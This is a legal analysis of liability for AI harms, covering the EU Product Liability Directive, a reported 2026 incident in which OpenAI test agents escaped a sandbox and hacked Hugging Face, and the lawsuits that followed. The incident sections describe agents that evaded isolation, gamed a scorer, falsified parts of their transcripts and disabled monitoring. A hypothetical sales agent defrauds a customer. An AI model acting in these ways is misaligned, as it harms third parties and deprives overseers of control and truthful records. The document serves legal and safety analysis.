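Under the development risk defence, a company avoids liability if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a company cannot rely on its own ignorance. According to the recitals, this includes knowledge that emerges while the manufacturer still controls the product. A developer that can still update its model would therefore find it hard to use the defence if researchers had discovered the problem since launch.

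The defence is hard to reconcile with recital 32, under which manufacturers remain liable for unexpected behaviour. Suppose an agent deletes a company's backups by a method that no researcher had ever seen. Whether the defence applies depends on how the defect is described. Nobody could have discovered the agent's tendency to use that method, but researchers already knew about the broader tendency to exceed instructions in order to finish a task. The broader description fits the recital better, because otherwise the defence would excuse manufacturers for almost any surprising act by an agent. No court has yet chosen between the two. Under the narrower description, victims would bear the losses from the uncontemplated hazards that Kovač worries about.

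Member states can withdraw the defence. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Hungary limits it for medicines and Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. A government could also abolish it for AI agents alone if it showed a public interest in doing so, notified the European Commission (the EU's executive) and waited up to six months for an opinion. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that national differences may lead claimants to choose the most favourable court.

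### Which harms count

Only people can claim, not companies. The directive covers death and injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health, so it would cover a diagnosed breakdown that a user could prove was caused by a defective chatbot. It also covers damage to property unless the owner used the property exclusively for work, but it covers loss of data only if the owner did not use the data for work at all. Legislators made the rule for data stricter to avoid too many lawsuits.

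Victims can recover financial losses that follow from a covered harm, such as wages lost after an injury. National law determines whether they can also recover for pain and suffering. Pure economic loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves create liability under the directive.

### The companion law that the Commission withdrew

Victims can still sue under national law for what the directive leaves out. In 2022, the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make some of those suits easier. It would have set common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof in claims based on fault, without creating strict liability. A claimant would have had to show that the defendant had breached a duty meant to prevent the damage. If the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced what the AI system did, the court would have presumed that it had. Companies as well as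 individuals could have used these rules to claim for any kind of loss that national law compensates.

The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 after concluding that Parliament and the member states were unlikely to agree on it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the withdrawal was part of a drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive. In a parliamentary debate in October 2026, the Maltese socialist Alex Agius Saliba called it "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which nobody hesitates to hold the manufacturer liable. She wants a new law that also covers the testing and development of AI.

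Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right group, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, its main AI law. But the Act works mainly through safety duties and fines, and fines do not compensate victims. Not everyone on the centre-right agrees with her. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, told Jahangir (*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, 2026) that the German conservative Axel Voss was among the members who saw gaps in the law after recent incidents involving AI agents.

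### Which countries have passed the directive into law

By Reed Smith's count, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished transposing the directive into national law by late summer 2026. Twelve states had draft laws, seven had taken preliminary steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany finished in October, when its parliament passed a law that takes effect on 9 December, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026).

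If a member state is late in passing the directive into national law, victims can be hurt, because a person generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until the state has done so. National courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they cannot rewrite that law.

### An agent that damages a stranger's business

Suppose a logistics company buys an AI agent from a software firm in 2027. The firm built the agent on another developer's general-purpose model. The company tells the agent to collect competitors' prices. The agent breaks into a wholesaler's server to get them and, in the process, wipes the wholesaler's order records. The wholesaler closes for four days and loses €400,000, but nobody is hurt.

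| Step | Result for the wholesaler |
|---|---|
| Product (Article 4) | Succeeds: the agent is software |
| Defendant (Article 8) | Succeeds against the software firm, and against the model's developer if the model was defective, but not against the logistics company |
| Defect (Article 7) | Probably succeeds: people can expect such an agent not to break into servers |
| Proof (Articles 9 and 10) | Would probably succeed with disclosure and the presumptions |
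| Unknowable risk (Article 11) | The defence probably fails: people already knew that agents could break into computer systems |
| Claimant (Article 5) | Fails: the wholesaler is a company |
| Harm (Article 6) | Fails: the records were for business use, and the rest is financial loss |

The wholesaler cannot recover compensation under the directive, however strong its evidence. It also cannot use the directive's help with proof, which is available only for claims under the directive.

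A florist who trades in her own name would do only slightly better. She can sue because she is a person, but she could not claim for her order records because they are business data. If the agent also wiped family photos that she had not backed up, she could claim the cost of restoring them. If it ruined a laptop she used both at home and at work, she could claim for that too. The wording of Article 6 might also let her recover the earnings she lost because the laptop was ruined, although she could not recover the same earnings if the agent had destroyed only her order records.

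The wholesaler can still sue the logistics company, the software firm or the developer under national law. French law can in principle compensate any kind of loss that someone's fault causes, while German law is much more restrictive about purely financial loss. In either country, the wholesaler would ordinarily have to prove fault and causation without the directive's presumptions, a burden that the AI Liability Directive would have eased.

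If the developer uses the agent internally and has never sold it, the developer still counts as a manufacturer, but Article 11 exempts it from liability if it proves that it neither placed the agent on the market nor put it into service. Putting a product into service means using it for the first time in the Union in the course of a commercial activity. A developer whose agent handles purchasing for its Dublin office has put the agent into service. If the developer were only running a safety test there, a court would have to decide whether the test was a commercial activity.

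A test in San Francisco probably falls outside the directive, even if the agent escapes and deletes a Parisian's family photos. The owner could argue that an agent acting on a computer in Paris is in use in the Union, but no court has ruled on this. The wholesaler's claim fails whether or not the use is internal, but internal use could deprive people of a claim for death or injury.

### Mass harm

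Two of the directive's rules would help claimants if one defective model harmed thousands of people. An organisation can sue on behalf of many victims where EU or national law allows it. Once claimants have proved one item defective, a court can find other items from the same production series defective without examining each one. This second rule should suit software because copies are often identical.

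The limits on covered harm matter more as the damage grows. If a faulty agent shut down a payment network for a week, most of the losses would be financial or would fall on businesses, so the directive would not cover them. If a terrorist killed people with a weapon designed on a model's advice, the directive would cover the deaths, and the terrorist's crime would not reduce the developer's liability for a defective model. But the victims' families would first have to persuade the court that the model's dangerous answer was a defect in the software and not merely information.

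Borders also limit the directive. Tran (2026) argues in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that no single state could regulate or remedy catastrophic AI harm. The directive gives 27 countries similar rules, but only for products that companies supply or use in the Union.

The directive does not cap liability. The 1985 law let states limit what a manufacturer owed for deaths and injuries from identical items with the same defect, and Germany set its limit at €85 million. Article 15 bars national laws and contracts from limiting what a company owes a victim. Suppose a defect causes €50 billion of covered injuries and the manufacturer has €5 billion in assets. Without the German cap, it stands to lose €5 billion instead of €85 million, which gives it much more reason to take care. But it would still be judgment-proof beyond that amount, and victims would go without nine-tenths of their compensation.

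The directive does not require manufacturers to carry insurance that might compensate victims when a liable company is insolvent. Article 8 allows member states to compensate these victims through special schemes, preferably without public money, but does not require them to.

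## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. No human told them to do it. Unlike in the Autopilot and chatbot cases, the agents' own decisions directly caused a stranger's loss. Nobody was hurt, and the victim was a company, like the wholesaler that has no claim under the European directive.

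### What happened

According to OpenAI's later technical report, the company was testing how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it already sold in a more restricted form. The other was a research model that only a few employees used and that OpenAI did not intend to release. The research model was responsible for most of the attack. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it ran the tests in a sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated from the internet and the company's other systems.

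OpenAI described the agents' attack on Hugging Face as "dangerous actions that no human directed", according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*.

OpenAI also let three outside researchers study the agents' behaviour, two from METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had discovered a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined the attack, even though they recognised that it was outside their assignment. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, so they looked for ways to fool the automated scorer. They entered Hugging Face's systems mainly to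 learn how the scorer worked.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of the server workers behind Hugging Face's dataset service and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and gained administrator-level access to part of the company's systems.

Published accounts disagree about how long the attack took. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a note from the law firm Ballard Spahr, reports roughly 17,000 actions in under two days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which began the state's lawsuit in November, puts the attack at about two and a half days. OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face to 11–13 July, which fits the longer figure. The shorter figure probably covers only the main burst of recorded activity. The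 episode lasted about five days if counted from 8 July, when the agents first reached the internet during these tests.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without naming a culprit. OpenAI, a customer, asked the next day whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, a security tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity on its internal systems. The investigation found Hugging Face credentials on 20 July, and OpenAI announced the connection the next day. The discovery that OpenAI's agents were responsible came nine days after the first intrusion.

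Soon afterwards, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the live systems of three organisations during similar tests. Cohen and colleagues report that Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but some test environments were connected. Two of the organisations had not noticed the intrusions. Lawyers have since brought a case over such incidents, and it also names Google, Meta and SpaceX.

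### Hacking laws and the need for intent

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the main federal law against hacking. Prosecutors use it to bring criminal charges, but anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation can also sue. The Act would suit a claim by Hugging Face because it counts the cost of investigating an intrusion and restoring systems as a loss, so the courts' usual reluctance to compensate purely financial harm would not matter.

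The difficulty is proving intent. The Act covers people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it, and people who knowingly send code to cause damage. Cohen and colleagues point out that no court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion. A company's intent ordinarily comes from the people who act for it, and nothing indicates that anyone at OpenAI wanted its agents inside Hugging Face.

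Cohen and colleagues see a possible solution in section 1030(a)(5)(B), which applies when someone intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage. They suggest that a company might be reckless if it runs a highly capable hacking model with its safeguards off and some connection to the outside world. But a claimant would still have to prove that the access itself was intentional, which would be difficult.

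The two precedents they cite leave the same gap. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program had spread through university, government and military computers and caused damage without further direction from him. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a federal court in Georgia found that a car owner had adequately alleged intent after a remote software update caused unintended damage. But Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers and Porsche chose to send the update, so both meant to gain access, even if they did not mean to do harm. OpenAI is more like a shooting range that wanted its guns fired only at the targets, but whose bullets landed in a neighbour's garden.

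A claimant could instead argue that OpenAI deliberately avoided learning what its agents were doing. American courts call this wilful blindness and often treat it as knowledge. The Supreme Court has required proof that the defendant believed a fact was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. OpenAI's staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission in late May, and they let a hacking test continue after an alert in June. But they investigated the alerts they received, and in early July they shut down a server that the agents had taken over. That looks more like poor judgement than wilful blindness.

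California's hacking law covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes the access. Because OpenAI set the agents running, causation is easier to argue than it would be under a law that covered only direct access, but the claimant must still prove that OpenAI acted knowingly.

The federal Act also bars civil suits for negligent software design, so it is poorly suited to a case about carelessness. Prosecutors may still try to stretch it to cover one. In June 2026, President Trump issued an executive order telling the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to access or damage computers illegally. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record why they relaxed each safeguard and who approved the decision, since a documented risk analysis can help defeat a claim of recklessness. But the same documents could show a jury that the company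 knew about the danger and went ahead.

### Was OpenAI careless?

Negligence fits the facts much better because it doesn't depend on what anyone at OpenAI intended. Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care in containing or monitoring its agents, and OpenAI's own report provides much of the evidence.

Agents in earlier training runs were already trying to get around the network controls in May, and by 26 May some had succeeded. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later, the agents' activity caused an internal server to fail, and investigators found that they had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and restricted what agents could do. It resumed hacking tests on 7 July. The next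 day, agents got onto the internet again by exploiting a different flaw. OpenAI now accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

In its defence, OpenAI could say that it fixed the weaknesses it knew about and that the agents then exploited an unknown flaw in another company's software. But a negligence claimant has to show only that harm of this general kind was foreseeable, not exactly how it would happen. The tests were meant to find out whether the models could discover and exploit weaknesses in software, so it would be hard for OpenAI to persuade a jury that it could not have expected them to find one.

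Hugging Face would also have to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the intrusion. Leaving every safeguard on would have defeated the purpose of the test, which was to measure what the models could do without them. Better isolation and monitoring are more promising. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI later ran its automated review system on records from the incident and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. A system that only raises alarms need not lower a model's measured capabilities, so OpenAI could probably have used it during the test.

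California does not let claimants use a defendant's later repairs as proof of negligence, because companies might otherwise be afraid to make them. Hugging Face therefore could not use the stronger isolation that OpenAI has introduced since July as proof. It could still use evidence of what OpenAI knew and could have done before the attack.

Hugging Face could find it harder to recover its losses than to prove OpenAI was at fault. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's highest court refused to let local businesses sue a gas company for negligence over income they lost when a huge leak drove residents away. The leak had not injured the owners or damaged their property. Hugging Face could argue that the agents interfered with its property when they altered its systems and copied its private code. But a court might decide that its only loss was the expense of engineers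 and investigators, and the claim could then fail no matter how careless OpenAI had been.

Hugging Face could recover its costs under the hacking statutes, but those require a state of mind that OpenAI probably did not have. A negligence claim requires only carelessness, but it may not cover those costs. Some scholars propose new negligence doctrines that would cover them.

OpenAI could also argue that Hugging Face and its customers share the blame, because the agents used credentials that the customers had left exposed online and exploited weaknesses in Hugging Face's own systems. Under California law, any carelessness by Hugging Face would reduce its award, but someone else's carelessness would not reduce what OpenAI owed it for economic loss, because each defendant at fault is liable for all of that loss.

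Anthropic's incidents involve a more familiar kind of mistake, leaving a test environment connected to the internet. A jury could decide whether that was careless without understanding how an AI model works. Intent would be even harder to prove than in OpenAI's case, since Anthropic believed the models were offline.

### A model that nobody could buy

Under strict product liability, Hugging Face would not have to prove that OpenAI was careless, but in California the rule applies to defective products that a company has put on the market. OpenAI never sold the research model and did not plan to. One reason for the rule is that a seller can spread the cost of accidents across its customers, and the research model had no customers.

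GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale, so a claimant might base a case on its smaller part in the attack. OpenAI would reply that customers could not buy the version in the test, which ran with reduced safeguards. Even if the underlying model had the same dangerous tendencies, no copy sold by OpenAI took part in the intrusion. As with the San Francisco test under the European directive, the defendant's best argument is that it had not yet released the version involved.

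The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI deliberately removes protections while it trains and experiments with its models, and that the models it is now developing are drastically more advanced than anything on the market. If so, a model may be most dangerous during development, when product liability does not apply.

### What AB 316 does

Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, usually known by its bill number, AB 316, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), they cannot argue in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

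Without AB 316, OpenAI could have argued that its agents' decision to break in had cut the chain of causation, as another person's crime often does. That argument would have become more persuasive as agents became more independent.

AB 316 does not impose strict liability. The claimant must still prove every element of negligence, and the defendant can still argue that it took reasonable care, that nobody could have foreseen the harm or that others were partly to blame. If OpenAI had taken all reasonable care to contain its agents and they had escaped anyway, a negligence claim against it would fail.

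AB 316's effect on California's hacking law is less clear. Suppose OpenAI defends itself by saying that no employee knew the agents were inside Hugging Face. A claimant might argue that this amounts to saying the agents acted alone, which is the defence AB 316 forbids. OpenAI could reply that it is only denying knowledge, which the claimant has to prove. OpenAI's reading fits the text better, because AB 316 removes a defence but does not treat an agent's knowledge as the company's.

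The rule also refers to harm to the plaintiff. That would be simple to apply if Hugging Face sued, but it fits less obviously if someone else did.

### The nonprofits' lawsuits

Hugging Face, the obvious claimant, is not a party to any of the three suits described here. That may be partly because it has a commercial relationship with OpenAI and because a lawsuit could cost more than it recovered. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit law group, filed the first suit in San Francisco on 29 September 2026. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LASST wants a court order rather than damages. The order would bar OpenAI and its agents from accessing computers without authorisation.

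LASST could not sue directly under California's hacking law, because only the owner or lessee of the affected computers or data can do so. It relied instead on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. A business that breaks another statute commits an unlawful practice, so LASST can base its claim on an alleged violation of the hacking law.

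LASST must also show that it lost money or property itself. It points to the staff time and money it diverted to deal with the incident. In 2023, the California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association, though resources spent on the lawsuit itself do not count. That ruling strengthens this part of LASST's case.

Knowledge is harder to establish. LASST alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). It relies partly on OpenAI's decisions to disable safeguards and to set the agents tasks they could not solve as intended. But OpenAI's report describes the impossible tasks as unintended. A company can also know that a test is risky without knowing that its agents are inside another company's computers.

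LASST also argues that OpenAI behaves unfairly when it leaves other people to bear the losses from its unsafe decisions, a claim that does not require proof of knowledge. This resembles Shavell's economic case for liability. Judges have more discretion under the unfairness test than under the hacking law, but they may hesitate to use it to set safety standards for an entire technology.

The order LASST wants has a similar weakness. One part would bar OpenAI from "knowingly accessing" other people's computers, which the law already forbids and OpenAI denies doing, but would not clearly prohibit another accidental escape. A wider part, against unfair practices that threaten the public with serious harm, would cover more but give OpenAI's engineers little guidance. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Lotz he hopes an order would push the whole industry to change how it develops AI. OpenAI called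 the suit "completely without merit".

On 12 November, four other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same law, with LASST among their lawyers. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that, beyond the Hugging Face incident, agents tried to hack a university's digital library, gained access to an Australian government healthcare database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and got past a paywall to see vote counts in Georgia. It is hard to say what a court would award for some of these incidents. A false report wastes detectives' time, but nobody may have a loss to claim for unless it sends them after an innocent person.

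### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI on 29 September, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Fifteen state attorneys general had also written to the company in August asking for more information, and Alabama's had issued a subpoena. On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its operating company in San Francisco.

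California Attorney General Bonta says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He blames a culture that valued growth and speed above safety. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta also accuses the company of obstructing the investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. He says it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

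Much of the case is about what OpenAI told the public. The state alleges that the company promised secure test environments and constant monitoring while breaking its own internal policies. This framing is shrewd because a deceptive business practice is unlawful in California even if nobody can prove that the company meant to deceive. Unlike LASST, the state also does not have to show that it lost money.

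*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a court order against the alleged practices, the return of money that people and organisations lost because of them, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from those practices.

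Whether the penalties would be large enough to matter depends on what counts as a violation. The table multiplies $2,500 by several possible numbers of violations, and its last row is hypothetical.

| What the court counts as one violation | Number | Penalty for each defendant | Total for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A loss of control during testing | 80 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| An agent that joined the attack | 700 | $1.75 million | $3.5 million |
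| An action recorded during the attack | 17,000 | $42.5 million | $85 million |
| A customer whom OpenAI misled | 1 million | $2.5 billion | $5 billion |

Courts have accepted high violation counts in cases about misleading statements. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, after a judge counted a large number of deceptive communications. The allegation that OpenAI deceived its customers could therefore expose it to far larger penalties than the hacking.

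Bonta's other claim is public nuisance. A public nuisance is something that unreasonably interferes with the health, safety or property of a whole community, such as a factory that fills a town with smoke. A public official can ask a court to order whoever is responsible to stop it, without waiting for residents to sue. The state argues that OpenAI's testing puts any computer connected to the internet at risk.

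California's courts have applied this idea broadly. In 2017, an appeals court held three companies responsible for lead paint in older homes because they had promoted it for indoor use knowing it was dangerous. The companies later agreed to pay $305 million. Other states have been more cautious. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid award, holding that public nuisance law did not cover the marketing of a lawful product. OpenAI's tests resemble the smoking factory more than either of those cases does, because the company controls the tests and can stop them.

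A nuisance claim also lets the court order changes to dangerous AI before the worst harm occurs, but the court must find that a danger still exists. OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards since July, so the state will probably have to prove that they remain inadequate. Boone notes that Bonta also relies on OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

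In a statement quoted by Smalley, OpenAI lists the steps it has taken since the incident, including publishing a detailed technical report, releasing an independent one and notifying the affected organisations. It also says that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. That argument has limited legal force. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court found the owners of two tugs at fault for not equipping them with working radios, even though most of the industry didn't either. By the same reasoning, if every AI company runs unsafe tests, all of them may be negligent.

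The point about openness deserves more weight, because OpenAI published an account of its own mistakes that anyone who sues it can now use. Other companies may conclude that they should publish less. Wijk and colleagues similarly write that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outside researchers in after serious incidents, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. Bonta answers that voluntary disclosure left out most of what his investigators needed. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes his demand for "the full universe of incidents known to the company".

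No court has yet decided whether any of these theories makes OpenAI liable.

### The incident and the five conditions

OpenAI is easy to find and sue, but Hugging Face knew whom to blame only after the two companies compared evidence. Unlike a Tesla, an agent doesn't carry its maker's name. If OpenAI had missed the connection or kept quiet, Hugging Face might never have had a defendant. The organisations that failed to notice Anthropic's models would not even have known they had a claim. As agents become better at hiding what they do, the first condition will depend more on whether developers detect escapes and admit to them.

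The law compensates this kind of harm unevenly, and the evidence is plentiful but imperfect. OpenAI kept records of what the agents did and how they reasoned, which most hacking victims never get, but the agents had tried to work out how to alter them. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated were falsified in places, though only on a small scale. They had six days on OpenAI's premises, and to read more than a thousand very long transcripts they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public, although the researchers say that, except where they noted otherwise, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

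A more basic limitation for a negligence claim is that the report covers what the agents did, not how OpenAI ran its investigation or what it plans to fix. A court would want to know why staff let the test continue on 27 June and why it resumed on 7 July. The outside researchers did not set out to answer those questions, so a claimant would have to get answers from OpenAI's documents and employees.

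Hugging Face can sue, and nothing published so far suggests that it lost more than OpenAI could pay. But the same kind of escape could have been much worse if the agents had entered a hospital's network or a power company's control system. That makes the incident a near miss, meaning it caused small, payable harm but showed that much larger harm was possible. If Hugging Face sued and won, its compensatory damages would cover what the agents did to it, but not the risk that they might have done far more damage elsewhere.

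## Negligence or strict liability for general-purpose AI agents

If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence, it would need evidence of carelessness from OpenAI's own files, and a court might still refuse to compensate a mostly financial loss. Ramakrishnan, who teaches at Yale Law School, thinks judges can fix both problems without giving up negligence, and his article makes the fullest case for basing AI liability on it. Most scholars prefer stricter rules, but many of them had self-driving cars or medical devices in mind. Ramakrishnan argues that rules designed for one kind of product or worker do not fit a general-purpose model, which can diagnose an illness, write software or run a sales campaign.

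### What product liability leaves out

American product liability applies when someone sells or commercially distributes a defective product. Ramakrishnan describes several ways a developer could cause deaths without selling or commercially distributing its model. An employee could steal a badly guarded model and use it in an attack. The developer could lend an outside testing organization a model it considers too dangerous to sell, without checking who works there. It could also use an unreleased model inside the company, as OpenAI did with the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

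Open releases are harder to classify. The developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download and alter the model. If the developer gives the model away to win business elsewhere, a court may treat that as commercial distribution. If the developer has no commercial motive, product liability almost certainly does not apply.

Negligence can apply to all of these cases, because anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owes a duty of reasonable care. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), Florida's Supreme Court held that a laboratory working with anthrax had a duty to guard against someone stealing it to kill people. A developer that stores a model able to help make a biological weapon is in much the same position.

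Judges could extend product liability to AI released for free, but that would expose people who did little wrong, because everyone in a product's chain of distribution is liable for its defects. If a nonprofit released a flawed model and a hobbyist built it into a free app, the hobbyist would be liable too.

Product liability can also lead a jury to focus on the wrong question. Under California's standard instruction on defective design, jurors weigh the design's risks against its benefits and consider safer alternatives. But if a developer's staff overlook clear signs that a customer is using a model to plan an attack, they have been careless in monitoring, even though the model's design may be as good as anyone could make it.

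Another common test is whether a product is as safe as consumers expect, which can leave out bystanders. After the Oklahoma City bombing, a federal appeals court rejected a claim against a fertiliser manufacturer partly because the victims could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. The European directive avoids this problem by basing its test on the safety that people in general are entitled to expect. Ramakrishnan is open to product liability for AI as a supplement to negligence, but not as a replacement.

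### Benefits that developers do not capture

His main objection to general strict liability is that it makes developers pay for all the harm they cause, while the market pays them for only part of the good they do. One of his examples is a developer deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine, when some users could use the answers to harm themselves.

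Suppose these answers are worth $10 million a year to society, of which the developer receives $1 million, and lead to $3 million of harm despite reasonable safeguards. Society's net gain is $7 million. But under strict liability the developer loses $2 million by answering, so it will train the model to refuse. Under negligence, the developer owes nothing if a court agrees that answering was reasonable, so it earns its $1 million and the public still gets the answers.

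Weil replies in *Your AI Breaks It?* that if faster AI development is worth its risks, developers and their customers should be willing to pay for the harm and carry on at roughly the same pace. In the example, this holds if users would pay at least $3 million for the answers. A hospital might pay that much for a diagnostic tool, but the users of a free chatbot probably would not, even if they benefit just as much.

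Economists who favour strict liability, including Shavell, would make up the difference with a subsidy. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change the model's answers. If the government gave the developer $5 million for research, the developer would receive the money whether or not the model answered medical questions, and would still save $2 million by having the model refuse them. Only a payment tied to those answers would help, and no agency could set the right payment for every useful thing a general-purpose model does.

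He cites vaccines as a precedent. Liability probably drove some valuable vaccines off the American market or reduced their supply, and the market revived after Congress protected manufacturers from lawsuits.

A broader worry is that applying tort law to AI with full force could slow innovation in one of the economy's most productive industries. American software companies grew up with little exposure to tort law, because their terms of service disclaimed responsibility and claimants struggled to prove that code had caused physical injury. Developers and business customers could instead divide the risks by contract, perhaps with AI systems negotiating the terms. That could work for a company whose AI agent deletes the company's own files, but not for a stranger who never signed a contract. If strangers cannot sue, developers have less reason to protect them.

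The argument from uncaptured benefits also has limits. When a model answers medical questions, the same activity does both good and harm, so discouraging the harm also discourages the good. But when an agent breaks into a hospital's computers, the break-in does no good. Ramakrishnan accepts that his objection would largely not apply to a narrow form of strict liability covering only egregious malfunctions, but he thinks negligence can achieve most of the same results.

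### The sales agent and the missing duty

In his central example, a careless developer's AI sales agent malfunctions and defrauds a customer. Suppose it lies about what she is buying and takes $5,000. She could sue a human salesman for fraud, but she cannot sue the agent, and nobody at the developer meant to deceive her.

Negligence does not help her either, because under *Ultramares* people generally owe strangers no duty to avoid causing purely financial loss. To show how crude this rule is, Ramakrishnan imagines a stock trader whose parrot escapes and talks about the market. Someone who buys shares because of what the parrot said cannot sue the trader. Existing law treats the developer of a fraudulent agent the same way, even though the developer built something that cheats people.

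Negligence law has a similar gap for emotional harm. If a chatbot has sexual conversations with a child who then suffers severe distress, the child may have no negligence claim. Courts allow these claims only in narrow circumstances, such as when someone sees a close relative killed.

Ramakrishnan proposes a new duty for developers to take reasonable care not to release agents that do things that would be intentional torts or crimes, such as fraud, if a human did them. He rejects a general duty to avoid causing financial loss or distress. Under such a duty, a programming teacher could be sued whenever a former student used the lessons to commit fraud, and users could sue a company for retiring a chatbot they had grown to love.

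He finds some support for the idea in *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023). New York's highest court, which had also decided *Ultramares*, let victims of a banker's fraud sue his employer for negligent supervision, although they had lost only money. The court emphasised that the employer knew or should have known that the banker was likely to commit fraud. Researchers have seen models deceive people in tests, which gives developers a comparable warning.

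The comparison is good but incomplete, because the banker was a legal person who committed a recognised wrong, and his employer's duty concerned how it supervised him. A judge in the sales agent case would have to treat the agent's conduct as fraudulent even though no one had committed fraud. Some judges would leave that decision to the legislature, particularly since one faulty model could mislead thousands of people before anyone noticed.

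### Proving that the developer was careless

Even with the new duty, the customer must prove that the developer breached it. Searching the developer's records costs money, and Ramakrishnan points out that expert witnesses can be hard to find because many people who understand frontier models (the most advanced ones) have worked for the leading developers, own shares in them or depend on them for access.

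His second fix adapts the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". If a barrel of flour falls from a warehouse window onto a pedestrian, a jury may infer that someone was careless without evidence of how the warehouse stored its barrels. Ramakrishnan would let a jury draw the same inference when an AI model clearly malfunctions. Courts could define a malfunction as conduct that would be a serious crime or intentional tort if a human did it, or that violates a clear expectation of safety.

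A mild version of the rule would allow, but not require, the jury to find the developer negligent based on the agent's behaviour alone. Under a strong version, the developer would lose unless it proved that it took reasonable care. The table compares the outcomes for the sales agent under current law and both repairs.

| What the customer must show | Current law | With both repairs |
|---|---|---|
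| The developer owed her a duty | Fails: she lost only money | Succeeds: the agent did what would be fraud in a human |
| The developer was careless | Needs evidence from the developer's records or an expert | The jury can infer it from the agent's conduct |
| The carelessness caused her loss | Must show that better care would have prevented the fraud | The same, though courts are often lenient when carelessness is clear |
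| Result | No compensation | Probably $5,000, unless the developer persuades the jury that it took reasonable care |

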